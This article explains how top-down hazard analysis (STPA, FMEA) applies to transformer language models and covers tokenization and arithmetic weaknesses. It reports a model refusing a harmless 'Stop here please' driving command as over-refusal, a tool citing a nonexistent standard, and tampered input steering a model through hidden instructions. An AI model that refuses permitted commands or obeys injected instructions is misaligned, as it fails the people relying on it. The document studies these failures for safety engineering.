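# Weaknesses of transformer language models that system-level hazard analysis misses

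## Hazard analysis and the inside of a language model

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause an accident before one happens. System-level, or top-down, hazard analysis starts from unacceptable outcomes and works down to the conditions and control failures that could lead to them. Engineers use it mostly on aircraft and other machinery that can kill people, and some now use it on software with machine-learned components.

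A transformer language model is such a part. It is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. It writes by repeating this step. GPT, Claude and Llama are all examples. When a company builds a product around one, a top-down analysis of the product eventually reaches a box marked "model", and the analyst has to explain why the model might produce the wrong text. Some possible reasons lie in how the model divides, weighs and generates text, and in how its developers trained it. Identifying them takes some knowledge of both hazard analysis and language models.

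### From a loss down to its causes

The best-known top-down method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook for practising engineers. STPA treats safety as a control problem: accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even when every component meets its specification.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in its legs reported touchdown. The legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors registered the vibration. The software then cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at 80 kilometres an hour. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal they were supposed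 to send, and the computer followed its specification.

An invented example shows how the method's four steps apply to a language model. A hospital runs an assistant built on such a model. When a patient is about to go home, the assistant reads the patient's record and drafts a discharge letter to the family doctor, with a list of medicines. A pharmacist checks the draft and either approves it or sends it back. The family doctor then prescribes based on the letter.

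**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss occurs when something a stakeholder values, such as a life, a vehicle, confidential data or a reputation, is damaged in a way the stakeholder finds unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control. They can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard. In the hospital, the loss is injury to a patient from treatment after discharge. That depends on what somebody prescribes, perhaps months later and in another town. The hospital does control what its letters contain, so a letter that leaves out a recorded drug allergy is a hazard.

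The handbook requires each hazard to describe the whole system, not a component. "The model makes a mistake" therefore does not qualify. It is a possible cause, and writing it down at this stage would narrow the search too early. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, which in this example is that every letter must state every drug allergy in the record.

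The length of the list depends a good deal on what counts as a loss. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to a simple assistant that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to help with the listing. They counted poor personalisation and higher costs as losses, as well as more serious ones. This produced 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders and 1,159 hazards, and they merged the hazards into 50.

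In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a hierarchy of controllers with the controlled process at the bottom. Commands go down the hierarchy and feedback comes back up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do, and a process model, which is its picture of the current state of things. In the hospital, the pharmacist controls the assistant, and the assistant controls the letter, which affects the patient's later treatment. The pharmacist's commands are to approve the draft or return it, and the draft itself is the feedback.

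An arrow in the diagram shows only that a command can be given, not whether anyone will give it or obey it. The diagram alone can still reveal a gap. For example, the pharmacist is responsible for catching missing allergies, but lacks the information to do so if they see the draft and not the record.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

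- The controller does not give the command: no braking after landing.
- It gives the command when it should not: braking during a normal take-off.
- It gives the command too early, too late or out of order: braking begins too long after touchdown.
- It stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long: braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

A properly written unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context, and a link to the hazard. The context has to be the true state of affairs and not what the controller takes it to be, since a mistaken picture is one of the causes that the analyst has yet to find. For the hospital, the chain so far runs:

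- **L-1 (loss):** A patient suffers injury or death from treatment after discharge.
- **H-1 (hazard):** The hospital issues a discharge letter that omits a drug allergy in the patient's record [L-1].
- **UCA-1 (unsafe control action):** The assistant provides a draft letter without the allergy when the patient's record lists a drug allergy [H-1].

UCA-1 should stay on the list despite the pharmacist's check. STPA assumes the worst case, in which the check fails, and nobody would deliberately design an assistant to omit allergies just because a pharmacist might catch the omission.

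**Step 4** identifies loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control action or the hazard could come about. In some scenarios, the controller gives a sound command that isn't carried out correctly. For example, the draft names the allergy, but the program that formats the letter cuts the line. The other scenarios explain why the controller gave an unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas list four causes: physical failure, a poor control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality, often because feedback was wrong, late or missing.

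In his newer procedure for this step, Thomas separates cases by what the controller received. If the record system never passed the allergy on, the assistant's input was wrong, and the analyst traces the fault back to the record system. If the allergy was in the text the assistant received and the draft still omits it, the analyst asks why the controller would make such a decision given correct information. To answer quickly, Thomas asks specialists in the component, which took under 15 minutes on one real project. His slower method is to go through a general model of a controller part by part, from its responsibilities to its interpretation of feedback. When the controller is a language model, both methods depend on someone knowing how the model works, and whether analysts get that far in practice is a separate question.

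Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction, from the bottom up. The analyst divides the system into elements, writes down what each is for, and lists the ways each could fail to do it. Under the international standard, IEC (2018), the analyst then traces the effects of each failure, both locally and on the whole system. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), which describes an earlier edition of the standard, notes that an effect at one level can become a cause at the level above. The 2018 standard covers software and human action as well as hardware, so FMEA, like STPA, can be applied to newer systems. An FMEA of the discharge assistant could find the missing allergy if someone had listed "omits an item" among the ways the model can fail. FMEA is less good at finding accidents in which no element fails. Leveson and Thomas write that in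 all the comparisons they cite, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, so their claim calls for some caution, but the lander supports them on this point. According to Thomas, a safety assessment that relied on failure-based methods did not catch the missing software requirement.

### From a text to the next token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that today's large language models use only the decoder. Their components are otherwise largely the same as in 2017.

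Before the model receives a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a vocabulary that the developers fixed before training. A token may be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. The line "Allergies: penicillin" might become five tokens, which the model receives as five numbers. In the hospital, the input includes the record and the request for a letter, usually preceded by a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developers that defines the task. All of this forms one sequence of tokens, which must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

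**Embeddings.** The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the token's embedding, and it has 512 numbers in the standard version of the 2017 model. The attention operation described next does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the model also needs information about position. Vaswani and colleagues computed a second vector for each position from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and added it to the embedding of the token there. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

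**Attention.** Up to this point the vector for "penicillin" is the same whether the word before it was "allergic" or "prescribed" (apart from its position). Attention is the operation by which each token takes in information from other tokens. From each token's vector the model computes three more, by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what a token is looking for, the key for what a token offers to be found by, and the value for what it passes on. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

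$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ is the matrix whose rows are the queries, one per token. $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values in the same arrangement. The superscript $T$ means that the rows of $K$ become columns, so the product $QK^{T}$ contains one number for every pair of tokens. That number is the dot product of a query with a key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The symbol $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, which is 64 in the 2017 model.

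Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. When $d_k$ is 64, the undivided scores therefore have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights.

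Softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. For a list $x$ of $k$ numbers, the share of the $i$-th is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{x_j}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718… and the sum below the line runs over the whole list. The model applies it to the score matrix one row at a time, as *On Dimension-Free Transformer* (2025) writes out in full, so that each token gets its own set of shares. Suppose a token has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the shares come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives 67 per cent of the first value vector, 24 per cent of the second and 9 per cent of the third, added together.

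The attention shares always sum to one, so increasing a token's attention to one position reduces its attention to others. A finite score always produces a share above zero, so the decoder sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their shares exactly zero. This prevents a token from drawing on the tokens after it, which in training would give the model access to the tokens it is learning to predict.

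**Layers.** A single set of shares would blend everything into one average, so the 2017 model ran eight attention operations in parallel. Each of these, called a head, had its own learned matrices, and the model combined their results. A small two-step network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention and this network together make up a layer, and both add their results to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. The 2017 decoder had six layers, each with an additional attention step to consult the encoder. Each layer works on the output of the one below.

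In this design, information passes from one token to another only through attention. For example, an allergy on the first page of a record can affect the last line of the letter only this way. One layer connects any token directly with any earlier one, however far apart they are, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to pass information along position by position. The drawback is that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the length of the text.

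**Probabilities and sampling.** After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The program around the model then picks either the most probable token or, in sampling, one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. From then on, the chosen token is part of the input, just like the text the user supplied.

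A discharge letter of a few hundred words takes several hundred such rounds. The letter mentions penicillin if, at some point in the text, its tokens are probable enough for the program to pick them. The model never looks up the allergy field and copies it, as an ordinary database program would. This makes the assistant hard to treat as a controller in STPA, because the analyst would like to inspect its control algorithm and its process model separately, and in a transformer both consist of the same learned numbers acting on the text in the context window.

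### Pretraining and post-training

Modern language models have billions or trillions of these learned numbers, called parameters, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Training sets their values in two main stages.

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The text needs no human labels because the next token is the correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn some arithmetic by completing "The square root of 4 is" and a fact about Virginia Woolf by completing a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*. It can also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences of the form "The professor said that he".

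Post-training aims to make this text predictor usable, able to follow instructions and hold a conversation, according to UC Berkeley's course slides *Post-training* (2026). Developers first continue training the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning. They then usually train it further on ratings of its answers, from people or automatic checks, so that highly rated kinds of answer become more probable. The architecture doesn't change, and the model still writes one token at a time.

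Using the model does not change its parameters. Text in the prompt, including worked examples, can alter what the model writes, but only while that text is in the input. When the pharmacist sends back a draft that omits an allergy, the correction can improve the next version of that letter. The model that drafts the following patient's letter is unchanged, unless the developers collect such corrections and train on them.

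### Weaknesses with nothing broken

Engineers usually use "failure" to mean that a part has stopped working as it did before, such as when a sensor dies or a wire comes loose. A language model can produce a bad letter even when the hardware runs perfectly and the software performs every multiplication correctly. An **intrinsic weakness** is a tendency to fail that comes from how a model is built or trained and is present even when nothing is broken. A **triggering condition** is a circumstance of use that turns an intrinsic weakness into a failure.

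The second term comes from car safety, where ISO (2022) uses a similar pair of concepts. Its example is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a motorway. The brake's perception has limited accuracy on every journey, and replacing the camera with an identical one would not change that. The triggering condition is whatever it was about that sign, on that stretch of road, that led to the mistake.

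For the discharge assistant, a triggering condition might be a feature of a patient's record or of the doctor's wording of the request. A loss scenario for UCA-1 should include this condition as well as the weakness. The hospital can't test a scenario as vague as "the model sometimes leaves things out", but if the scenario also specifies the kind of record with which this happens, the hospital can collect such records, run them through the assistant and count the missing allergies.

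## Where a top-down analysis stops short

The claim that top-down analysis misses failures that come from the technology itself can mean three different things about STPA:

- An analyst has nowhere to write such failures down.
- An analyst can write them down, but nothing in the procedure brings them to mind.
- The procedure leads to the effect, such as a missing allergy, but supplies neither its cause nor its frequency.

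The STPA handbook alone refutes the claim that there is nowhere to write them. The other two claims are stronger, but both need qualifying.

### What the handbook covers

In the last step of STPA, the search for causes, Leveson and Thomas divide flaws in the control algorithm into three groups. The program may fail to carry out the specified algorithm, the specified algorithm may itself be wrong, or an algorithm that was once adequate may become inadequate as conditions change. They also divide flaws in the process model into categories, one of which covers a controller that receives correct information but "interprets it incorrectly or ignores it".

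Their example for that heading is an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The brake controller treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, and does not brake. The measurement is correct, since the wheels have stopped turning, but the aircraft is still moving.

The hospital's missing allergy fits under the same heading if it was in the text the model received. An analyst using STPA can record this without stretching the method, and can also record that a model misreads a word because of how the tokenizer split it, or agrees with a doctor's mistake because of how its developers trained it.

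But the headings are very general. Leveson and Thomas write that the specific reasons for a flawed algorithm may depend on the application, and they leave the analyst to find them. They could fill in the brake example because they know what anti-skid systems do to wheel speed. An analyst who didn't know that might not think of the example from the words "interprets it incorrectly" alone.

### Thirty spoken commands

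A test of voice-driven car control shows which causes an analyst could find using the handbook and which require knowledge of language models. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover ran an open-source system called Talk2Drive. Its speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text. A language model reads the text along with a standing prompt about the driving situation, and the model's answer selects a small program that operates the vehicle.

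Researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, with no car moving, and repeated the exercise with four models. Ten commands were for a motorway, ten for a junction and ten for a car park. The researchers timed every response and compared each action the models chose with the choice of a simple program that picks an action from keywords.

| Model | Agreement with the keyword program | Longest total delay | Response to "Stop here please" |
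|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 4.6 s | refusal |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 4.5 s | stop |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 105.1 s | stop |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 5.2 s | stop |

The agreement figures are weak evidence about safety because the keyword program itself makes mistakes. It responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, and all four models scored a point for choosing the same lane change. As Feakins and colleagues point out, a disagreement could mean that the model interpreted the driver's request better than the program did, or that the model chose something dangerous.

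GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that was Talk2Drive's default, responded to "Stop here please" by apologizing and saying it could not assist. An STPA analyst would already have listed this unsafe control action, since "the controller does not provide the stop command when the driver asks to stop" is the first of the four standard types. Identifying the cause is harder. For an ordinary controller, the analyst would consider causes such as a power failure, a lost signal, or an internal state that wrongly showed the car as stopped. "The model declines the request" belongs on the list too, but only someone who has worked with language models is likely to include it, because conventional brake controllers don't decline requests.

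Feakins and colleagues attribute the refusal to over-refusal, in which a model trained to turn down harmful requests also turns down harmless ones. They did not test this explanation, but they reported no transcription problem for the command, which suggests the fault lay with the model and not the speech recogniser.

The handbook gives the analyst a good start on the long delays. In one of its loss scenarios, the brake command arrives too late because of processing delays inside the controller, so anyone who follows the examples would ask about delay. But the handbook can't show how long the delays will be. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, took 17.5 seconds on average and 103.2 seconds at worst, not counting speech recognition. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly three kilometres in 103 seconds. Feakins and colleagues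 gave up on testing a larger model from the same family because it was even slower. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for use in cars, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one family of models in one set-up.

In another case, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech recogniser passed on an empty text. Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a change to the left lane. Most programmers would make an ordinary controller reject an empty command. A language model continues whatever text it has, which in this case was presumably just the standing prompt, so it can produce a command that nobody gave. STPA covers this under commands given when they should not be, but the analyst again has to know that a model may act on an empty input.

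Feakins and colleagues set out only to show that these failures can happen, and thirty commands are enough for that but too few to estimate how often they happen. A model that refused 9.5 per cent of such commands, each independently of the others, would still refuse none of the 30 about one time in twenty, since $0.905^{30}\approx 0.05$. Three models obeyed the one command that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, but this doesn't show that they would always obey it. The commands were also chosen to cover a range of situations and were not a random sample of what drivers say.

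### How far analysts get in practice

The handbook allows an analyst to go inside the controller, but in all 31 papers surveyed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the smallest unit in the control structure was a whole component. The papers applied STPA to systems with machine-learned parts, many of them self-driving cars, ships and robots. Only two modelled how the system was developed as well as how it operated, although machine-learning failures often originate in the training data or the training process.

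The survey is from 2023, so it covers almost nothing on language models. Its illustration still carries over. For an emergency brake controlled by a neural network, ordinary STPA yields the statement that the component does not provide the correct signal. Qi and colleagues went inside the network and came up with more specific reasons. For example, one of its layers examines its input through a small moving window, and if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big, the layer extracts too little information. They add that a more complete list of causes would need experts in the type of learning involved. So even people who extended STPA to the inside of a model found that the diagram did not supply the knowledge. (They also rate their extended method as more comprehensive than plain STPA, but this is their own verdict on one example.)

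In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) report that producing a reasonably complete list of hazards from a "blank page" is very difficult and slow, even for specialists in AI and in the field where the system is used. They worked for the US Defense Department on assistants that look up documents and pass them to a language model. To make the task easier, they prepared six standard scenarios for analysts to adapt, including one in which output of unacceptable quality goes undetected.

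The poor-quality scenario would cover the discharge letter that omits the allergy. Under it, Charnetzki and Pomales list output that is incorrect, irrelevant, incomplete, biased or overly certain, along with a few other faults. Nearly all of these describe the output, so someone could tick "incomplete" for the hospital assistant and still not know which letters are at risk. The questions attached to each scenario come closer to identifying those letters because they cover circumstances of use, such as whether the documents contradict each other or whether users will set tasks that need complex reasoning. These are triggering conditions, and whoever wrote the questions evidently knew where language models tend to go wrong.

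### Cause and frequency

Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave frequency out of their analysis. They argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They have also seen people on real projects dismiss hazards as "marginal" or extremely unlikely when there was a plausible way for them to occur. On this view, guessing the probability is worse than leaving it out, because the guess gives people an excuse to stop investigating the hazard.

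This argument is good for a new aircraft but weaker for a product built around an existing language model, because the model can be run before the product is finished. Counting missing allergies across a thousand old records would give a measurement rather than a guess, though it would apply only to one version of the model, one prompt and one kind of record. The hospital cannot test every weakness that a specialist might name, so knowing roughly how common each one is would also help it choose which to test. Charnetzki and Pomales add this step to their STPA-based method by having AI specialists judge how prevalent each scenario is likely to be and the system's users judge how much harm it would do. For the models themselves, they suggest standard tests and the developers' published documentation.

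The cause of a failure can be harder to find than its frequency. A company that builds on someone else's model has no say over its training data and, as Feakins and colleagues note, minimal access to its technical specifications. The carmaker can discover that a model refuses to stop, and perhaps which wordings trigger the refusal, without ever learning what in the training caused it. For a safety assessment, that may be enough. If the hospital knows that allergies go missing mainly from long records, it can test long records and give them extra checks even without knowing the cause. Knowing the mechanism still helps, because it suggests which other records might cause trouble before anyone has tried them.

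### The case for looking at the system first

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue in *From Silos to Systems* that AI assessment has the opposite problem because it already spends too much effort on components and too little on how they interact and how people build and use them. Assessors usually check datasets, models and user interfaces separately, often in different teams even within one company, with nobody responsible for the whole. A classifier may satisfy a fairness rule when tested alone but behave differently when combined with a harmful training dataset. Problems that several people each consider minor can add up, and a change to one part can cause a failure in another.

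*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews partly support this complaint. Practice at these companies was fragmented. One product manager, for example, could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check that a dataset used for testing was representative. But practice was less centred on components than the complaint suggests, because the interviewees generally began by mapping possible harms to people, and the engineers' tests of model properties were only one part of the work.

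Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems. One warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one generates images for artists who are planning videos. They drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, which covered development as well as use. The unsafe control actions fell into three groups:

- A controller malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that does not release enough insulin.
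- Somebody makes a poor design decision or misuses the system. For example, the team preparing the sepsis data might include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, which is what the system is meant to anticipate.
- People fail to coordinate, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before the launch.

The loss scenarios included a lack of feedback between the people who make a dataset and those who later train a model on it, and doctors misunderstanding an alarm. Testing the model would reveal few of these. Measuring the model's accuracy also would not reveal that the pharmacist checks a discharge letter without seeing the record. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from an analysis of AI coding assistants inside the companies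 that develop them. It recommends using model evaluations and system-level hazard analysis together, since each finds problems the other misses.

In their loss scenarios, Rismani and colleagues put everything that might go wrong inside a model under one heading, "technical challenges", which covers any component that works erroneously, whether a pump, a model or a filter. They explain that developers do not control what a model learns and sometimes do not understand it, and that this makes it hard to draw a system boundary around the model. This is a sensible reason to focus elsewhere, but it leaves the contents of the model unexamined. They did not compare their results with a component-level analysis of the same systems, so the case studies can't show which approach finds more. They acknowledge that their method needs expertise and time and that its results depend on the analysts' assumptions.

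The two complaints are compatible. Rismani and colleagues mostly criticise assessments that begin with a model or a dataset, whereas the surveyed STPA papers begin with losses and stop at the edge of the component. The real disagreement is over where to spend the next hour of work. Someone who favours the system level can argue that a good check on the output protects the patient whatever went wrong inside the model, including failures that no specialist has thought of. For example, a pharmacist who compares every letter with the record can catch a missing allergy without knowing why it is missing.

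This argument is strong where the check is thorough, but weaker where the check depends on somebody noticing an error, because nothing in a fluent letter shows the reader that a line is missing. The cause of the error also affects which checks will work. For example, a hospital might have a second copy of the same model compare the draft with the record. If the first copy missed the allergy because the record was too long, the second may well miss it for the same reason. An analyst who had written only "model omits allergy" would have no grounds to suspect this.

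### An analysis of a tool with a language model inside

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to software that uses language models to carry out STPA. The controllers in their diagram are the language model, a set of automatic validity checks, a step that compares the answers of several models, a gate that controls which reports may leave the system, and the engineer on call. They identified the first six entries in the table below by going through the four types of unsafe control action. The last two come from the paper's introduction, which describes failures "familiar to anyone who has deployed" such a tool. The paper does not sort the entries into these levels.

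| Hazard or failure | Level | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs a call to the model | System | Record-keeping |
| Results come from different model versions without anyone noticing | System | Version control |
| The tool's written principles change between runs | System | Version control |
| The comparison step reports total disagreement because the models labelled the same items differently | System | The matching program |
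| A report goes out by email with errors unresolved | System | The release gate |
| Someone tampers with the system description and steers the analysis | Both | No check on the input, and a model that can follow instructions hidden in it |
| The tool cites a safety standard that does not exist | Model | Fabrication |
| The tool writes a requirement too vague to test | Model | The model's writing |

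Tetteh and colleagues attribute such failures to the tool around the model, not to any single model. This fits a missing log entry, but it fits the invented standard less well, because the model produces the false reference and the tool only fails to catch it. Most of the entries that came from working through the control structure were faults in the surrounding software, while people who had used these tools already knew about the invented standards.

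Tetteh and colleagues also tested how much the analyst matters. They turned the results of their analysis into eight principles for governing the tool, such as keeping a log of every call. They then had language models analyse the tool from a written description and searched the output for each principle. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight, while a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, recovered three. Because the tool, the procedure and the description were the same, Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the capability of the model was the limit. Carlucci and colleagues similarly expect that different human analysts with the same sources would plausibly arrive at different sets of hazards.

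Other results in the same paper complicate that conclusion. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded the description from 227 words to 490, adding detail but no new components, the weaker pair also recovered all eight principles, so the amount of detail may have mattered as much as the choice of model. With no written principles in its prompt, the weaker pair averaged 4.7 over three runs, compared with 3 when it had the full set. Scores come from a keyword search, so longer output tends to score higher, and no human safety engineers have checked them. Seven of the eight principles deal with records, versions, matching and release, so a full score would not show that a human or AI analyst could list the ways a language model itself goes wrong.

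## How text is split into tokens and what the model then cannot see

Some of a language model's errors originate in the tokenizer, before the model runs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted this method from a data-compression algorithm. Translation models of the time were limited to vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent words their own vocabulary entries and builds rare words from smaller pieces.

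### Byte-pair encoding on four words

The algorithm starts from single letters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and counts again. The developers decide how many of these merges to make.

Sennrich and colleagues use a tiny sample that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. These words use ten different letters. The pair "e" and "s" occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair "s" and "t" also has a count of 9, and in a tie the program takes the pair it met first. (The original version also puts a mark at the end of each word, which the table leaves out.)

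| Merge | New piece | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | es | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | est | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | lo | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | low | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the sample, but the merges turn it into "low" and "est". If the ten letters are numbered 1 to 10 and the merged pieces 11 to 14, the model receives 14 and 12.

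These two pieces happen to be meaningful parts of a word, but the algorithm merges pieces based only on frequency. Three more merges would turn "newest" into a single token and leave "lowest" in two. Real vocabularies are much larger. Those of the ten open models that Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested in *GlitchPatch* have between 32,000 and 262,144 entries. Most tokenizers also attach a space to the word after it, so a word can have a different number in the middle of a sentence than at the start of a line.

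The numbers 14 and 12 do not indicate that the word has six letters or begins with "l". The model can learn such facts from its training text, such as passages that spell words out, but it must learn them separately for each token.

### Counting letters

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters count the characters in a word. When the models answered directly, they were right for 97.7 per cent of English words that form a single token and 46.2 per cent of words that take six or more. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 100 and 75 per cent.

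Models do best on words that are a single token, even though the individual letters are not in the input. This is probably because they have learned the length of a common word as a fact, whereas for a rare word they have to know the length of each piece and add them up. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count, so Larni and colleagues also used random strings of the same length as the English words. Tokenizers cut these into smaller pieces, averaging about 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English. Across all their tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier.

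Stronger evidence comes from changing only the split. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B its input one letter per token, without retraining it. Its accuracy at counting a given letter rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), adding information about letters to each token's embedding improved counting by 14.8 per cent. That model could not write a word backwards with or without the added information, though, so the inability to see letters is only part of the problem.

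How serious this weakness is today depends on the model and the task. Small models such as Llama 3.2 3B still count letters at close to chance, according to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). In tests by Larni and colleagues, models with 27 billion parameters or more mostly scored at least 90 per cent on four simple tasks, such as deciding whether a word contains a letter, after seeing four worked examples. But the best model succeeded 6.75 per cent of the time at copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words. Reasoning doesn't always help, and with four examples it lowered Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent. Larni and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. They recommend leaving exact positions to ordinary code, which handles them without error.

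### Numbers in uneven pieces

Some language models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the tokenizer, which often splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9". The last tokens are then 11 and 9, and 11 is greater. Software versions and chapter numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, may also contribute. The doses 0.25 mg and 0.5 mg have the same pattern, since the smaller dose has the larger number after the decimal point.

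Addition shows more clearly what uneven pieces do. Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people put the commas in from the right. One of the problems that Zheng and colleagues used comes out like this:

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
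| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

In the right-hand column, each group of the sum comes from adding the two groups above it and any 1 carried from the right. For example, 913 + 482 = 1,395, which gives 395 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, the sum has one more digit than the numbers above it, so its groups do not line up with theirs. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, the same model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

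Other families, including Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, give each digit its own token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this changes the task. A model that writes 578 as one token must predict all three digits in one step, while one that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately predicts them in three steps and, in training, gets a separate correction for each.

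Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that the model carries in the same direction as it writes. The best models that read and wrote single digits got every sum right, while the best that read and wrote whole numbers got 85.3 per cent right. The researchers conclude that the tokens a model writes matter and the tokens it reads hardly do. The training curves fit this conclusion better than the final scores, which were 98.9 per cent for models that read digits and wrote whole numbers and 98.6 per cent for models that did the opposite.

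*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the sum. All the models became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the model did better when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the numbers, they were most often off by three places. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which give each digit its own token, were usually off by one. The models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so splitting numbers into digits does not prevent misalignment.

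Running code removed most of the errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program, and it failed only when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, and writing a discharge letter doesn't require adding 20-digit numbers. The sums that matter in a hospital are short, such as a total daily dose, and ordinary code can do those too.

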